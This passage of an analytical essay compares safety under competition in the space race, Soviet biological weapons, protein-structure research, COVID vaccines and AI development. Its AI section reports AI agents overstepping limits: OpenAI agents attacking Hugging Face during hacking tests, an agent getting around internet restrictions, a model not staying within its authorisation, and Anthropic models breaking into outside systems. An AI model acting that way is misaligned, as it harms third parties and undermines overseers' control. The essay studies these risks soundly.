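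The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, a history based partly on recordings of the mission, reports that most of the designers still recommended putting a crew on the next flight, in which two ships were to meet in orbit. At least three officials objected at different stages but were outvoted. General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told Polish radio that haste had killed the Apollo astronauts and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. About a month later, nine days before the launch, engineers reported at least 101 faults in the two ships. Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he lacked confidence in the mission but didn't have strong enough grounds to oppose it.

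Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April 1967. One of his spacecraft's solar panels failed to open, so controllers cancelled the second launch and told him to return. His main parachute jammed in its container, and his reserve parachute became tangled with the small parachute that should have pulled out the main one. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour, killing him.

The inquiry concluded that air pressure from the cabin had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. None of the three test flights could have revealed the problem, because two of the ships never landed and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. Four drop tests had not revealed it either. Some engineers thought the real cause was sloppy work at the factory, which had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. According to The Space Review, the second ship had the same fault whichever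 explanation was right. If Komarov's solar panel had opened, the second ship's three cosmonauts would probably have died as well.

Another test without a crew might therefore have revealed the fault without killing anyone. The case that racing caused a death is stronger here than for Apollo 1, because Soviet managers knew their test flights had failed and went ahead partly to catch up with the United States. But The Space Review also blames two political anniversaries that year and a system that discouraged dissent. Even the people who objected to the launch had not suspected the parachute. Vasily Mishin, who led the design bureau, complained in 1990 that officials had never let his engineers work in peace, yet he denied that deadlines had led to mistakes.

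### What the two countries changed

NASA restricted flammable materials in the cabin, fitted a quick-opening hatch and added emergency oxygen. It classed all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous and set up a flight safety office independent of the mission managers. The next Apollo crew flew in October 1968, 20 months after the fire.

Soviet engineers gave the parachute a larger, cone-shaped container with polished walls and added a separate system for releasing the small parachute. They also flew several Soyuz ships without crews before a cosmonaut went up again in October 1968, 18 months after Komarov's death.

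These delays show that cutting safety doesn't always make a competitor faster. Suppose a precaution takes two months and an accident would stop flights for 20 months. Even a competitor that cares only about time should take the precaution if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than ten percentage points. In April 1967 NZPA-Reuter's *Apollo Disaster* reported that the fire might have lost the United States first place in the race to the Moon. Soyuz 1 crashed two weeks later. NASA still landed on the Moon in July 1969, partly because it could keep developing its Moon rocket without crews while it rebuilt the spacecraft.

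Neither country gave up the race after the inquiries. A majority of the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences said that safety should come before target dates but that missing the 1970 deadline would be "regrettable". Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy added that a later landing would not be a disaster, and warned NASA not to treat the original schedule as an order.

### Accidents without a race

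Racing was probably not the main cause of these accidents. If it had been, spaceflight should have become much safer once the race was over, but NASA lost two Space Shuttles long after it had won the race to the Moon.

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of its boosters. The night before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had known about damage to the seals for years and was straining to reach 24 flights a year. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February 2003 because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Investigators found that managers had come to accept foam strikes as normal and were under pressure to meet a 2004 deadline for the International Space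 Station.

| Accident | Deaths | Time until the programme's next crewed launch |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 (1967) | 3 | 20 months |
| Soyuz 1 (1967) | 1 | 18 months |
| *Challenger* (1986) | 7 | 32 months |
| *Columbia* (2003) | 7 | 30 months |

No rival was about to overtake NASA at the time of either Shuttle accident. Managers had set themselves ambitious schedules, and earlier successes had made a known fault seem harmless, much as they had before the Apollo fire. Schedule pressure can therefore arise without a race.

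Accident rates can't tell us how much the race added to the danger of spaceflight. Up to the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union launched 33 crewed missions and lost the crew of one, or 3 percent. The Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or 1.5 percent. The difference could be chance, because even at the Shuttle's rate, 33 missions would have had about a 39 percent chance of at least one fatal loss. Spacecraft were also newer in the 1960s, which would have made them more dangerous even without a race.

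During the space race, both the American and Soviet programmes resumed crewed flights after fatal accidents much sooner than NASA did after the Shuttle accidents. Competition may have shortened the pauses, but the repairs were also different, and NASA was a larger and older organisation by the 1980s.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

Tucker and Mahan (2009) write in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The American programme had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah. Infections killed three workers at Fort Detrick between 1951 and 1964.

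In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. It would continue only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. The following February he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. According to Time's *Banning the Germs*, the Pentagon had insisted that the United States needed such weapons to match the Soviet Union, but Nixon rejected the argument.

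Nixon gave up biological weapons even though secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. By giving them up, the United States could create the false impression that they weren't worth having. Nixon was also facing criticism at home and abroad over the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

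The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so biological weapons added little to its security, and it stood to lose if they spread. Its leaders could therefore prefer restraint even if the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program, which means the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

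Inspections would have been difficult because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, and a laboratory that tests an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax. Inspectors would have had to visit many civilian and military sites, which could have exposed other secrets, the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and helped to administer it while secretly expanding its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons under the cover of civilian medical research. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person, as well as anthrax, which normally doesn't.

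### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to the University of Texas Medical Branch, a maintenance worker at Compound 19, a military plant, removed an air filter from a vent and nobody replaced it. When production started again, spores blew out over the southern edge of the city.

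Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the plant. According to the National Security Archive, the agencies re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. They also learned that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. Ustinov had led the commission on the Soyuz 1 accident 12 years earlier.

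None of this was proof, and outside scientists could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced. The researchers estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores.

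The wind limited the damage. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told the American television programme Frontline that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. His figure is a guess, but far more people would have been in danger.

### Racing, secrecy or poor practice?

The immediate cause of the accident at Sverdlovsk was a missing filter, an ordinary maintenance mistake that could have happened in a factory with no connection to a race. There is no evidence that the workers forgot the filter because they were hurrying to beat the Americans.

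Secrecy made the mistake more deadly. Prompt treatment with antibiotics can save people who have inhaled anthrax, but Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military didn't tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. It would also have been harder to put such a plant next to a city if the programme had been public.

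Rivalry helps to explain why the plant existed. An ordinary vaccine factory has no reason to make anthrax spores fine enough for people to inhale. But by 1979 the Soviet Union was competing with an American programme that had closed ten years earlier, though Soviet leaders may have believed it was still running.

### What Soviet officials believed

Alibekov, who moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek, has said that he and his colleagues were convinced the Americans had kept a secret biological weapons programme. They were wrong, but the Soviet Union was hiding its own weapons work behind civilian research, so its officials could easily imagine the United States doing the same. The United States may also have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed the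 Soviet Union false reports of a continuing biological programme.

To anyone with these suspicions, American openness about closing the programme was weak evidence that it had really closed. Suppose a Soviet analyst thought the Americans were equally likely to have stopped or to be cheating, then learned that part of Fort Detrick had become a cancer research centre. If an honest country would certainly make this change and a cheating one would make it 80 percent of the time as a cover, the analyst's estimate of the chance that the Americans had stopped would rise only from 50 to 56 percent.

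Soviet scientists had also pressed for a modern programme to use new discoveries in genetics, and the military may have wanted an advantage over a rival that had stopped, so distrust may not have been the main reason for the Soviet programme. If so, Soviet leaders were in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof of American compliance would have made cheating more attractive unless inspectors could also detect Soviet violations.

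Alibekov's own experience fits both explanations. He sincerely believed in an American programme until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the programme had ended. His superiors had an interest in keeping their own programme, and by his account they still wanted a report saying that the American one continued.

### How the cases score on the four variables

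| Variable | Race to the Moon | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's share of the prize | High, because only one country could land people first, but the prize was mainly prestige | Low, because being first brought no lasting advantage |
| Military value | Low for crewed flights, though early crews flew on rockets based on missiles | Disputed: American leaders thought they could do without the weapons, while Soviet leaders expanded their programme |
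| Reversibility | Deaths were permanent, but each country could stop, redesign and fly again | Nobody could recall escaped spores, though a country could restart a closed programme |
| Verifiability | High for launches, lower for failures and plans | Very low |

The R-16 missile had much greater military value than a Moon landing, but its accident doesn't show that military value makes accidents worse. The accident killed far more people than Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 together mostly because more people were standing near the rocket.

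Accidents in the space race hurt the competing countries, which both lost crews and time. Wanting to avoid these losses didn't make them careful enough beforehand. Concern for their own people had more effect after an accident, when they knew what to repair. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, most of the victims had no part in the decision to make anthrax, and the officials responsible could escape many of the consequences by lying about the leak.

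The United States and the Soviet Union could see each other's launches, but this did not slow the race to the Moon. They weren't trying to agree on a limit, and Soviet leaders could see from the Gemini flights how far behind they were. The two countries agreed to a limit on biological weapons, but neither could check whether the other was keeping to it, and American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint. We can't attribute this to the lack of verification alone, because Soviet leaders might have wanted the weapons anyway.

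In 2001 the United States also helped keep the convention without inspections by rejecting a draft agreement that would have added them. According to the National Security Archive, it worried about the effect on defensive research and on companies' confidential information. It had been able to stop its biological weapons program in 1969 without checking on the Soviet Union because it still had nuclear weapons. A state that depended on the technology it was giving up would have taken a much greater risk by stopping without such checks.

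## Is there measured evidence that competitors take less care, and are AI developers doing so?

Accident histories can't show how careful the same people would have been without a rival, so researchers have run artificial races and studied real ones in which mistakes were common enough to count. The strongest finding comes from biology, where scientists who were more likely to face competition worked faster and produced lower-quality results. The evidence about AI companies is harder to interpret because they have loosened some safety promises but also paused some of their own work.

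### A laboratory race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had pairs of people online run competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

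Only a player who won or tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed data from 338 of them. Most of those excluded had run out of time or failed a test of the rules. The maximum risk was set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows how often people acted unsafely from the second round on, and what two players would earn in an average race under the rules.

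| Maximum risk | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 each | £1.22 each | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 each | £0.54 each | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 each | £0.14 each | 56% |

Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they would be unsafe, but those choices didn't predict it. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. People in that group were somewhat more willing to be unsafe, but this wasn't reckless, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones at that risk.

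When the maximum risk is 90 percent, two players who are always unsafe give up almost nine tenths of what they could have earned. But against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Participants may therefore have cared less about the maximum risk than about getting just ahead.

### Did falling behind make people less careful?

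After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that participants tended to make unsafe choices after their rival had made one. A participant who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafely had about a 70 percent chance when the rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round.

The effect of falling behind is much less certain, so the paper's title overstates its results. When both players had just been safe, being one step behind was associated with a rise in the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After making an unsafe choice themselves, participants who were behind were slightly less likely to make another.

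The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can suggest how people react to each other once a race has started, but not whether the race made them take more risks. Even those findings are only associations, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game.

The rule that only a winner could suffer a setback limits the comparison with dangerous technologies. A laggard who took risks and still lost kept its earnings, so it had little to lose by gambling to catch up. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it. When the danger is shared, a laggard's recklessness could cause a disaster whether or not it won, and people might behave differently if they knew that.

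### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, people 56 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table compares the human results above with those for four models, each based on ten races at each level of risk.

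| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied far more from one another than copies of one model did. Some people were almost always safe and others almost never were.

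In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. But when the instructions described the company's boss as someone who liked risk, the order reversed, and it was unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues think this happened because unsafe choices put a player in the lead, so the leaders were often those already inclined to take risks. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had been unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

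Wording had a much larger effect than position in the race. Describing the boss as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised the models' rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but could work out how a round changed the state of the game only 22 percent of the time. The researchers did not run this main test on the models in the table.

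These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for companies when studying AI races. They would matter more directly if a company let such a model decide how much testing to do, since a sentence in the model's instructions could change its decision.

### When scientists race to publish

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied real competition in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists can improve a structure by working on it longer, but a rival may publish in the meantime.

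Suppose a scientist could make a paper 4 percent more valuable by working on it for another month, but publishing second would halve its value. If there is a 2 percent chance that a rival will publish during that month, the expected loss from waiting is 1 percent, so the scientist keeps working. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is 5 percent, so the scientist publishes now.

Hill and Stein tested this reasoning on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Its records include measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, which gave them an objective score for quality. They also knew when each team collected its data and when it submitted the finished structure. They counted two teams as racing if the second had already submitted a structure of the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public.

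They then used what was known about each protein in advance to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. Races were over 60 percent more common among the most promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) than among the least promising (the 10th percentile). Scientists finished the most promising structures about two and a half months sooner, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

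### Was it the race or the difficulty?

Important proteins might be harder to study, which could lower quality even without a race. Larger proteins are usually more difficult, but when Hill and Stein accounted for size, the estimated effect on quality shrank by only about 10 percent. The pattern also held when they compared different projects by the same lead scientist, so it doesn't just reflect careless scientists choosing popular topics.

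Their best comparison uses structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins and have less interest in publishing first. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, while other scientists published more than four fifths of theirs. If important proteins were harder to study, these groups' work on them should have been worse too.

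It did, but by less. For unpromising proteins, both kinds of scientist produced work of similar quality, and the gap grew as the proteins became more promising. By subtracting the trend among the structural genomics groups, Hill and Stein estimated how much of the decline came from competition:

| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising proteins against least promising | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
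| The same, minus the trend in structural genomics groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins against those of other species | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

The estimate of 0.4 may be too low, because the structural genomics groups probably also cared somewhat about competition. The last row uses human proteins, which attract more races because they are useful for medicine, although on average they are no larger or more complex than other proteins.

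Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in several fields, randomly varying how much competition an imaginary project faced. Scientists who believed the project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Their answers describe what they expected to do rather than what they did, but the random assignment rules out differences in project difficulty as an explanation.

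Speed did not always reduce quality. The structural genomics groups finished more than a year sooner than other scientists on average, partly because they rarely wrote papers about their results. Quality suffered when scientists stopped improving a structure because they feared a rival.

The damage in this field was mostly repairable, because later teams usually produced better versions of the same structures, at a typical cost of $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost a total of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Some weak structures also had consequences outside the field, since about 35 percent of structures from ordinary laboratories were too blurred to meet a common standard for designing drugs.

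This is good evidence that competition can make skilled professionals less careful, even when their reputations depend on their work. But the size of the effect may be different for dangerous technologies. A poor protein structure doesn't kill the scientists who produce it or harm their competitors, so these scientists had less reason to be careful than people facing a shared disaster would have.

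### Why the vaccine race did not lower the testing standard

Structural biologists decide for themselves when their work is good enough to publish, but companies racing to produce a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 could not do the same in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's medicines regulator, said in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases in a large trial. In October it added, in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), that companies seeking emergency approval should follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose.

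The race was intense, but a company couldn't win by skipping these tests. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech tested their vaccine in a trial with more than 43,000 participants and announced on 9 November that it worked, a week before their closest rival, Moderna. They still waited until 20 November to apply for approval, because they had not yet completed the two months of follow-up.

The companies saved time by taking financial risks instead. They overlapped stages of testing that are normally done in sequence and began large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments reduced this risk by ordering doses in advance.

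Askell and colleagues attributed the care drug companies take to regulation, liability and customers. The US government had protected COVID-19 vaccine makers from most lawsuits, yet testing stayed thorough, which suggests that regulation mattered more than liability in this case. The Russian government, by contrast, approved the Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after tests on only 76 people. Russian officials presented it as a national first and named it after the first satellite. Later results suggested that the vaccine worked, but such small trials could not have shown that.

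A fixed standard doesn't catch every danger. In April 2021 American officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a rare type of blood clot among nearly 7 million recipients. If those were the only cases, a trial that gave the vaccine to 20,000 people would have had only about a 2 percent chance of including one. Officials could detect the problem later and stop the injections, so the remaining risk was at least partly reversible.

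The vaccine race shows that a common minimum standard can keep competition from reducing care, provided the regulator can define a good test and keep out products that fail it. It doesn't show that competition has no effect on care, because the companies might have tested less if the FDA had let them.

### AI safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies are closer to the biologists' position, because no American regulator has to approve a new AI model before its release. Frontier developers write their own rules about when a model is safe enough. Unlike structural biology, however, AI has no similar group working without competitors to serve as a comparison. Public evidence can show what companies promised and did, but it rarely shows what they would have done without a race.

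Some AI developers have rules that explicitly depend on what competitors do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) said that whether the company followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

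Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy resembles the behavior of the leader in the Armstrong model, whose safety depends on the size of its lead. Recent leads in AI have been short, so the conditions for a pause might rarely arise.

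In these cases, the companies themselves name competition as a reason to take less care. That is stronger evidence than a critic's guess about their motives, but a clause that allows weaker safeguards doesn't prove that a company has weakened them.

Such clauses need not be harmful, because a company that stays careful as long as its rivals do gives them a reason to be careful too. Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies for their game and found that starting safe and then copying the rival was the only stable one at a maximum risk of 90 percent. But a player in the game always knows what its rival has just done. Suppose each of four AI companies has a 10 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that a rival has dropped its safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 34 percent, and if that company then weakens its own safeguards, the others have a real reason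 to follow.

There is also some evidence of reduced testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some of its latest models, compared with months previously. People familiar with the testing linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, including through automation. The shorter time alone doesn't show that the tests were less adequate, because an automated test may find as much in a day as people find in a week.

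### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted delays in the summer and autumn of 2026, mostly after their own systems caused trouble. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out computer tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

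OpenAI soon stopped work again. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate other software. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

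A few days later OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July, when it said its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. It later stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

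These decisions are evidence against the strongest claim about AI races, that no company can stop unless everyone does. OpenAI stopped valuable work while its rivals were free to continue. By November, Anthropic and Google held first place in the two rankings described earlier, so OpenAI may have lost ground by pausing, though the rankings can't show that the pauses were the cause.

However, the companies acted mainly after something had gone wrong, much as NASA and the Soviet space programme did after their fatal accidents. They also had selfish reasons to stop, because an AI agent that attacks another company exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, whether or not there is a race. The pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment, or to one that would mostly harm other people.

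Competition may also have contributed to the accidents. Critics can reasonably suspect that companies under less pressure would have secured their tests better before giving powerful agents so much freedom. But this is an inference, and the faulty restrictions and badly configured tests that the companies describe could also occur at a company with no rivals. We also don't know whether the pauses would have lasted longer without competition.

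### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that countries cooperate on the same problem. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace development and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

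Employees at the companies had already supported the idea in the July statement, but not all of the companies' leaders agreed. Three days after the essay, Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Amodei's and Altman's calls for coordination imply that competition is making them move faster than they think wise. They are in a good position to know, but companies that call for common rules may be acting out of self-interest, as Bueno de Mesquita noted, and such rules could also protect the current leaders from new competitors. Their statements are evidence that they feel pressure, or want others to think so, but don't show how much less care they take as a result.

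Using outside evaluators, which they promised to do alone, may reveal problems and reduce a company's secrecy somewhat, but the company can go on working at full speed. None of the three men promised to slow down by a stated amount if the others did the same. Their rivals would have learned more from such an offer than they did from general agreement.

### What the White House Accord leaves free

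On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump described it as morally binding.

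The accord could still improve safety. An auditor might find a weak restriction like the ones that failed in the summer, and directors may find a written warning harder to ignore. If all six companies pay for similar checks, none of them falls behind by doing so, which is an advantage over a promise made by one company alone.

Under the accord, a company can still release an AI model that an auditor objects to without breaking any law, whereas the FDA could keep a vaccine off the American market until the company had done the required tests. The accord also lets each company decide how quickly to develop more powerful AI, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

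Trump had little wish to use the accord to slow AI development. A few days before the signing he said that the United States would not be putting on the brakes, and on the day itself he vowed never to "stifle" AI. A company that wanted to slow down would therefore still have to do so alone or persuade its competitors to join it. Chinese developers did not sign, so even if all six companies complied fully, the problem of verification between states would remain.

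The accord is also weak evidence about whether competition had already led to carelessness. Governments and companies may adopt safety checks because it had, because accidents have alarmed the public, or because they hope to avoid stricter laws. We can't tell from the signatures which of these reasons mattered most.

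## Do the historical comparisons hold for AI?

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said the United States must win the AI race just as it won the space race. Others compare AI to the Manhattan Project. These comparisons help only if AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that make a race more or less dangerous. The table compares the technologies on the four variables and marks entries "disputed" where experts disagree.

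| | Nuclear weapons | Spaceflight | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's share of the prize | Low in the long run: the American monopoly lasted four years | High: only one country could land people on the Moon first, though the prize was mainly prestige | Low: being first brought no lasting advantage | Disputed: leads have lasted months, but AI that improves itself might extend one |
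| Military value | Very high: even a small arsenal can deter an invasion | Low for crewed flights, though early crews flew on rockets based on missiles | Disputed: American leaders gave the weapons up while Soviet leaders wanted more | Disputed: AI already helps drones find targets, but it may never overcome nuclear deterrence |
| Reversibility | Mixed: countries could end alerts and tests, but not undo deaths or contamination | Fairly high: both countries could stop, redesign and fly again | Low: nobody could recall escaped spores | Disputed: a company can withdraw a model it hosts but not published weights, and people might not regain control of a powerful system |
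| Verifiability | Mixed: satellites could count launchers but not warheads | High for launches, lower for failures and plans | Very low: the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons | Disputed: inspectors could count chips in large data centres, but would struggle to find small training runs |

How AI rates on each of the four factors is disputed, partly because "AI" covers both today's models and superintelligence. Today's models are commercial products with some military uses, and rivals have usually matched them within months. A superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage would be a larger prize than any of the older technologies offered, and its mistakes might be impossible to correct. The older cases are therefore a better guide to competition over today's models than to a race for superintelligence.

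### Companies lead, and most uses are civilian

Governments ran the Manhattan Project, the Moon programmes and the biological weapons laboratories, but private companies lead AI development. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China.

A race among companies can be less dangerous than one between states, because a government can make all its companies follow the same safety rules, whereas no one could do that for the United States and the Soviet Union. Industries sometimes set up their own safety bodies too. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

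Rivalry with China makes such rules less likely. In May 2026 the White House postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new AI models. President Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. According to Ferguson, the weaker order Trump signed in June asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Having companies in the lead makes racing safer only if their government is willing to regulate them.

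AI also allows more competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing something reckless, the chance that at least one did so would be about 52 percent. Most of these projects have too little computing power to be very dangerous now, but that could change as methods improve.

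AI's many civilian uses make it harder to stop. President Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had little use for them, but any country that gave up AI would lose far more. An agreement would have to ban some uses and allow others, often in the same data centres.

On the other hand, civilian uses give countries less reason to race. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that the country with the most advanced models will not necessarily benefit most, because the benefits come from using AI across society. Suppose one country's best model is 10 percent more useful than its rival's, but 40 percent of its firms use AI and 60 percent of the rival's do. If all firms are alike, the rival gets about 36 percent more benefit. A government that accepts this argument would put more effort into adoption and less into being first to the next model.

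### No agreed finish line, and easy copying

The race to the Moon had an obvious end, but the AI race has no end that everyone accepts. This could make racing less dangerous, because speed matters less in a long race, as in the model of Han and his co-authors. But the pressure to race may also never stop, and small risks add up over time. A 1 percent chance of disaster each year becomes a 26 percent chance of at least one disaster over 30 years.

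Competitors may also wrongly believe that the race has a finish line. Many people at leading American companies expect that AI will soon start improving itself very quickly, so they may act as if the race were short.

AI developers have less reason to hurry if rivals can copy their advances. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) use this example to argue that a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. They add that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

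If a rival always follows six months behind, a leader that reaches a dangerous capability a year sooner causes the rival to reach it a year sooner too. The lead is still six months, and both sides have a year less to do safety research beforehand.

Some leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. AI methods are easier to copy, but AI also depends on advanced chips, so a lead in computing power could last longer than a lead in ideas.

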